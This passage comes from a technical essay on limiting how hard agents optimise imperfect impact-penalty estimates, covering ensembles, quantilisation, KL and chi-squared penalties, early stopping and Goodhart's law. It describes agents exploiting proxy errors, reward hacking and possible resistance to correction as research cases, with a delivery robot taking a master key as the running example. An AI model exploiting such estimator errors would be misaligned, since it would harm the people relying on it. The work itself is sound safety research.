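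Collecting data on the planner's own plans should be more efficient than collecting more random experience. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, only a fraction *p* of the answers matters for a given prompt, and whoever gathers the data doesn't know in advance which ones. Nearly all data on the planner's own plans are relevant. The designer should keep the old data too, because an estimator trained only on unusual plans may get worse at ordinary ones.

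When the designer fixes one exploit, the planner may just find another. Language models trained on preferences tend to write longer answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. So the designer has to repeat the other checks after each round, with a fresh second estimator if the old one helped to select the new training data. If the gap shrinks from round to round, the estimator is catching up. Even when a round finds no new errors, a better planner or a harder search might still find some, so the designer has to start again whenever the planner improves.

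If each round of retraining reveals errors as large as the last, the estimator isn't keeping pace with the planner, and more retraining of the same kind is unlikely to change that. Garrabrant acknowledged that designers may have to depend on systems that aren't very robust to scale, and wrote that they should then be careful not to push those systems too far.

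## Limiting how hard the estimate is optimised

If the estimator can't stay accurate as the planner becomes more capable, the designer can accept an imperfect estimate and change how the agent uses it. The agent could treat plans with uncertain impact as more harmful, pick at random among good plans instead of taking the best one, or stay close to a policy that people trust. The designer could also stop training before the estimate becomes unreliable. All four methods reduce the damage from estimation errors but also reduce task performance to some degree.

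### Penalising uncertainty

An agent that simply subtracts the estimated penalty treats a guess about a strange plan as if it were as reliable as an estimate for a familiar one. A pessimistic agent subtracts an upper estimate instead. One way to get an upper estimate is to train several estimators separately (an ensemble) and see how much they disagree:

upper estimate = average estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates

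where k sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the delivery robot again chooses between the corridor and the master key. The corridor has a reward of 0.5 and an exact penalty of 0.1, and the master key has a reward of 0.9 and an exact penalty of 1.0. The robot has five estimators, λ is 1 and k is 2. For the corridor, the estimators give 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. For the master key, four give 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but the fifth, which learned from a robot that had a key, gives 0.7.

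The last row of the table shows what happens if no estimator has ever seen a robot with a key, and all five give the master key the same penalties as the corridor. (These numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Average estimate | Upper estimate | Score with average | Score with upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Master key, one estimator has seen a key | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
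| Master key, no estimator has seen a key | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Pessimism reverses the choice and keeps the robot in the corridor if one estimator has seen a key. But if none has, the robot copies the key whatever the value of k, because the estimates for both plans have the same spread.

Pessimism therefore relies on the estimators disagreeing wherever they are wrong, so each needs its own data, as does the second estimator used for checking. Pessimism also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar but harmless plans, such as using a lift for the first time.

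The agent can also be pessimistic about which auxiliary goal matters by penalising the largest change in any goal instead of the average. This helps when damage affects only one goal. Suppose there are eight goals, and each learned value has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of σ. An action that changes one attainable value by 3σ and leaves the other seven alone has an average penalty only 0.24σ above that of a harmless action. With the largest change, the gap is about 0.9σ. But the penalty for a harmless action also rises, from 1.13σ to about 2.5σ, so the agent is more likely to do nothing. And if the damage affects none of the eight goals, neither penalty reflects it.

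### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative to maximising called quantilisation. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, illustrates the problem with maximising through the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution *D* over plans, such as the routes that human couriers take. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how often each occurs in *D*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the couriers, and as *q* approaches zero it maximises the score over the plans in *D*.

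The safety guarantee takes two steps. Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* of the distribution makes each remaining plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let *h(a)* be the harm done by plan *a*, which must never be negative. Multiplying both sides by *h(a)* and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q

The derivation doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds even if the estimator is wrong about every plan. An exact impact penalty can serve as *h* because it is never negative, and so can any damage that the penalty leaves out. Quantilisation therefore limits the harm from specification error as well as estimation error.

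A smaller *q* improves the score but loosens the bound. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and capture everything except a hidden harm, which averages 0.01 under the trusted distribution.

| Fraction q | Average score | Upper bound on expected harm | Score minus bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
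| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

As *q* shrinks, the score rises slowly while the bound on harm grows in proportion to 1/*q*, so the best guarantee here comes from choosing among roughly the top 3% of plans.

Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar limit if the *n* plans come from a trusted distribution. The agent can choose only from the plans it draws, so expected harm is at most *n* times the distribution's average.

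The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If couriers borrow the master key on one trip in twenty, and those trips score highest, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.05 may use the key every time. The designer also has to apply quantilisation to whole plans. If the agent quantilises each step separately with *q* = 0.1, a sequence of five steps can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

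The main drawback is that a quantiliser can't find plans outside the trusted distribution. This matters little for delivering boxes, but a lot for a task that people don't know how to do.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise KL divergence from the model they started with. The penalty is meant to keep the model producing outputs for which the reward estimates are still accurate. A designer could likewise start a robot with a policy that people trust and penalise divergence from it.

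Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy can fail completely when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. The policy can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while achieving no more true value than the starting policy.

Suppose that, under the trusted policy, the chance of a plan whose score is too high by more than *t* is 1/*t*³. A new policy picks plans with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before. This raises its expected score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of 0.15. It could instead pick plans with errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000. The expected score again rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0024. Under a lighter, exponential tail, where the chance of an error above *t* is e^(−t), both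 policies would have a KL divergence of about 10. (The numbers are invented, but the construction follows the proof.)

An impact penalty gives partial protection against this kind of failure, because the penalised score cannot exceed the highest possible task reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules the failure out. But the harm may be unbounded. A KL divergence of 0.0024 is enough to raise the chance of a catastrophic plan from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁴. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 could raise it to at most 10⁻¹⁴.

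Capping the penalty itself would be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Likewise, if the cap equalled the penalty for breaking a vase, the robot would incur no greater penalty for burning down the building.

When errors have light tails and are independent of true value, the result is much better. If true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then raises it without limit. But the independence matters. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 for plans with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The proxy is unbiased at every true value, yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre plans with lucky errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value levels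 off at about 1 instead of rising without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but among the plans with errors, those with true values near 1 need the least luck to reach a high score.)

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. The distribution for 30,000 random token sequences was less clear for one model, but consistent with a light tail. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that would make the exploit worthwhile. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. Kwa and colleagues could not search every possible text. They think the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depended on true value.

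### Limiting the states an agent visits

Another weakness of KL penalties on actions is that an agent can change each action only slightly and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulator where a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less at each step. Its actions stay close to the trusted policy's, but the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

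They instead propose penalising changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. They measure the change with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy does things the trusted one almost never does. In the heavy-tailed example above, the second policy has a KL divergence of 0.0024 but a χ² divergence of about 10 million.

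Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

where each gain is the improvement over the trusted policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. If the right-hand side is above zero, the agent has certainly improved on the trusted policy.

The formula also applies to a quantiliser that chooses one plan, for which χ² is at most 1/*q* − 1. With a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores, picking from the top 10% guarantees a true gain of about 0.5. Picking from the top 1% guarantees no gain, because the formula subtracts 4.3 from a proxy gain of only 2.7.

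Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best strength they found for each penalty. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
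| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Plant-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the language model, limiting actions is the same as limiting states, because each answer counts as a single action. In the other four environments, the χ² limit on states and actions did better than the limit on actions, and the difference was clear in glucose monitoring and the gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, it still fell far short of an agent trained directly on the true reward, which reached −2.65.

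A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't pick the best strength this way. The theory suggests a value, but computing it requires *r*. The method also needs a second network to estimate how much the occupancy measures differ, and a planner might exploit that network's errors too.

The guarantee covers only states and actions that the trusted policy sometimes reaches. Restricting the robot to those would keep it away from the master key if the trusted policy never touched it, but would also rule out every useful plan involving something new.

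### Stopping early

Occupancy measures also help explain why optimising a proxy often works at first and then does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of its occupancy measure times the reward, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

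Training on a proxy moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which inside the solid is the proxy's own direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true return also rises. When the point hits a face, it must slide along it, and this new direction may lower the true return. As training continues, the angle between the point's direction and the proxy's widens, so the true return becomes more likely to fall.

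This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. If the path is at an angle φ to the proxy, it could be as much as φ + θ from the true reward, and the true return may fall once that sum exceeds 90°. The proxy return gained per unit of distance travelled is proportional to cos φ, so training should stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

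With θ = 30°, the agent stops when its proxy return is rising less than half as fast as it would if the agent moved straight along the proxy's direction. This guarantees that the true return never falls during training. If the gain per unit of distance falls steadily, the stopping point also has the highest return of any point on the path under the worst-case true reward within θ of the proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on randomly generated rewards in gridworlds and other small environments. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation got stronger. With the stopping rule, it never fell. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because the rule stops as soon as any permitted true reward could fall, even though most would keep rising.

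The rule fails if θ is too small, and may then give no protection. For an impact penalty, the designer could calculate the angle between the exact and estimated penalised rewards in a small gridworld. The angle to what people care about is harder to obtain, but Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward.

They also derive a pessimistic rule that considers all policies, not just those along one training path. It maximises the lowest return that any true reward within an angle θ of the proxy could give. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the proxy return, equal to tan θ times the size of the proxy times the size of the occupancy measure's component perpendicular to it. Unlike an ensemble, the rule covers errors that every estimator shares, if θ is large enough to include them.

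### How much information a safe objective needs

These remedies would matter less if designers could write a proxy good enough to maximise. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that writing such a proxy for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractical amount of information.

In their model, a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome and gives the agent a proxy reward. The proxy depends only on outcomes, which is what they mean by "consequentialist". The designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and maximises the proxy.

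They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between the results of two agents. The first agent acts without knowing anything, so it is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over. The second agent knows its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward. Its result is far worse because it would rearrange the world to suit that reward.

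Their main theorem says that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1/p) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

bits of information about the true reward. V† is the catastrophe threshold. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes. The KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. The last quantity, *p*, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments.

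The factor 1/*p* appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome and would then need another, so the proxy has to contain something like a long list of safe outcomes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent that runs software for a company, one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The bound depends heavily on these quantities. With a threshold of 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.01 and a *p* of one in a billion, it is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not a prohibitive amount of data. The bound is astronomical only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or hard to reach.

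The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other. In a second version, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and *p* refers to the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups may be no easier to reach than single outcomes, but that seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent could nearly always reach some outcome in the group "the box arrives and nothing else changes much", which would put *p* close to 1 and make the bound very small.

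An impact penalty with an inaction baseline also falls outside the theorem. The baseline depends on what would happen in the actual environment if the agent did nothing, so the designer hasn't fixed the objective in advance. A designer can avoid catastrophe with very little information by penalising every departure from inaction heavily enough, though the agent would then be useless. The theorem is still a warning about the task reward and any fixed list of things to protect.

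Marklund and colleagues then consider a less capable agent. Their "Goldilocks' Law" concerns an agent that receives a KL penalty for departing from the best policies available without any knowledge. If some of those policies are sometimes better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised at some strength, does better than those policies on average. The result doesn't apply to every proxy, guarantee a large improvement, or show how to find the right strength.

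### The case for a limit in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues more generally for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. It argues that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisers stop short of the best solution. The objective also differs from what the developers want. Developers can't know beforehand at what point further optimisation will turn these gaps into serious failures, and by the time they find out, the system may be able to resist correction.

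The weakest step is the claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Karwowski and colleagues can locate a safe stopping point given a bound on the angle between proxy and true reward, and designers can get evidence about that bound in small environments. Maier and colleagues exempt gaps that someone has characterised mathematically, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can characterise the gap for very general systems. That seems much more feasible for a delivery robot than for a system that can acquire new abilities.

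### Whether milder optimisation is enough

A common objection to all of these remedies is that they weaken Goodhart's curse without removing it. The earlier model with normal errors supports this. When the agent took the best of 1,000 plans, a fifth of the apparent reduction in the penalty was error. With λ at 1, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% gets an apparent reduction of 1.46 and a true reduction of 1.17, so the error is smaller but still a fifth of the apparent reduction. The remaining errors may also accumulate if the agent makes many choices that each depend on the last.

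One reply is that a bounded task only needs a bound on harm. Suppose a courier's plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fire. A robot that picks at random from the top 1% of such plans has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one. Over 100 deliveries the total risk is at most 1%, and the designer can decide whether the deliveries are worth it. Over 100,000 deliveries the bound allows an average of ten fires, so it no longer guarantees anything useful.

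Critics also doubt that an agent can do much better than chance without optimising hard. This matters less when the agent starts from a trusted distribution, since the top 1% of couriers' plans should be quite good. The reply works for a limited number of familiar tasks, provided the designer can estimate how dangerous the trusted plans are. It doesn't work for open-ended tasks or tasks where people have no good plans to imitate.

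### Evidence from impact penalties

None of the experiments above used an impact penalty as the proxy. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models for language, Karwowski and colleagues generated rewards at random, and Laidlaw and colleagues' five environments had no such penalty. The closest test on an impact penalty is Overman and Bayati's, because their agent chooses only among actions that a language model proposes. If the model proposes five, the expected harm of the chosen action is at most five times the average for the proposals. But they designed the method to adjust λ, not to study this limit.

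A designer could test quantilisation on AUP in a gridworld small enough to compute the exact penalty. The trusted distribution could come from a policy that does the task slowly but safely, and the estimator should have known blind spots, such as having no broken vases in its training data. The designer would then lower *q* and compare the estimated and exact penalties, as in the earlier check that used a stronger search. If the exact penalty starts to rise while the estimated one keeps falling, *q* is too small for that estimator in that gridworld.
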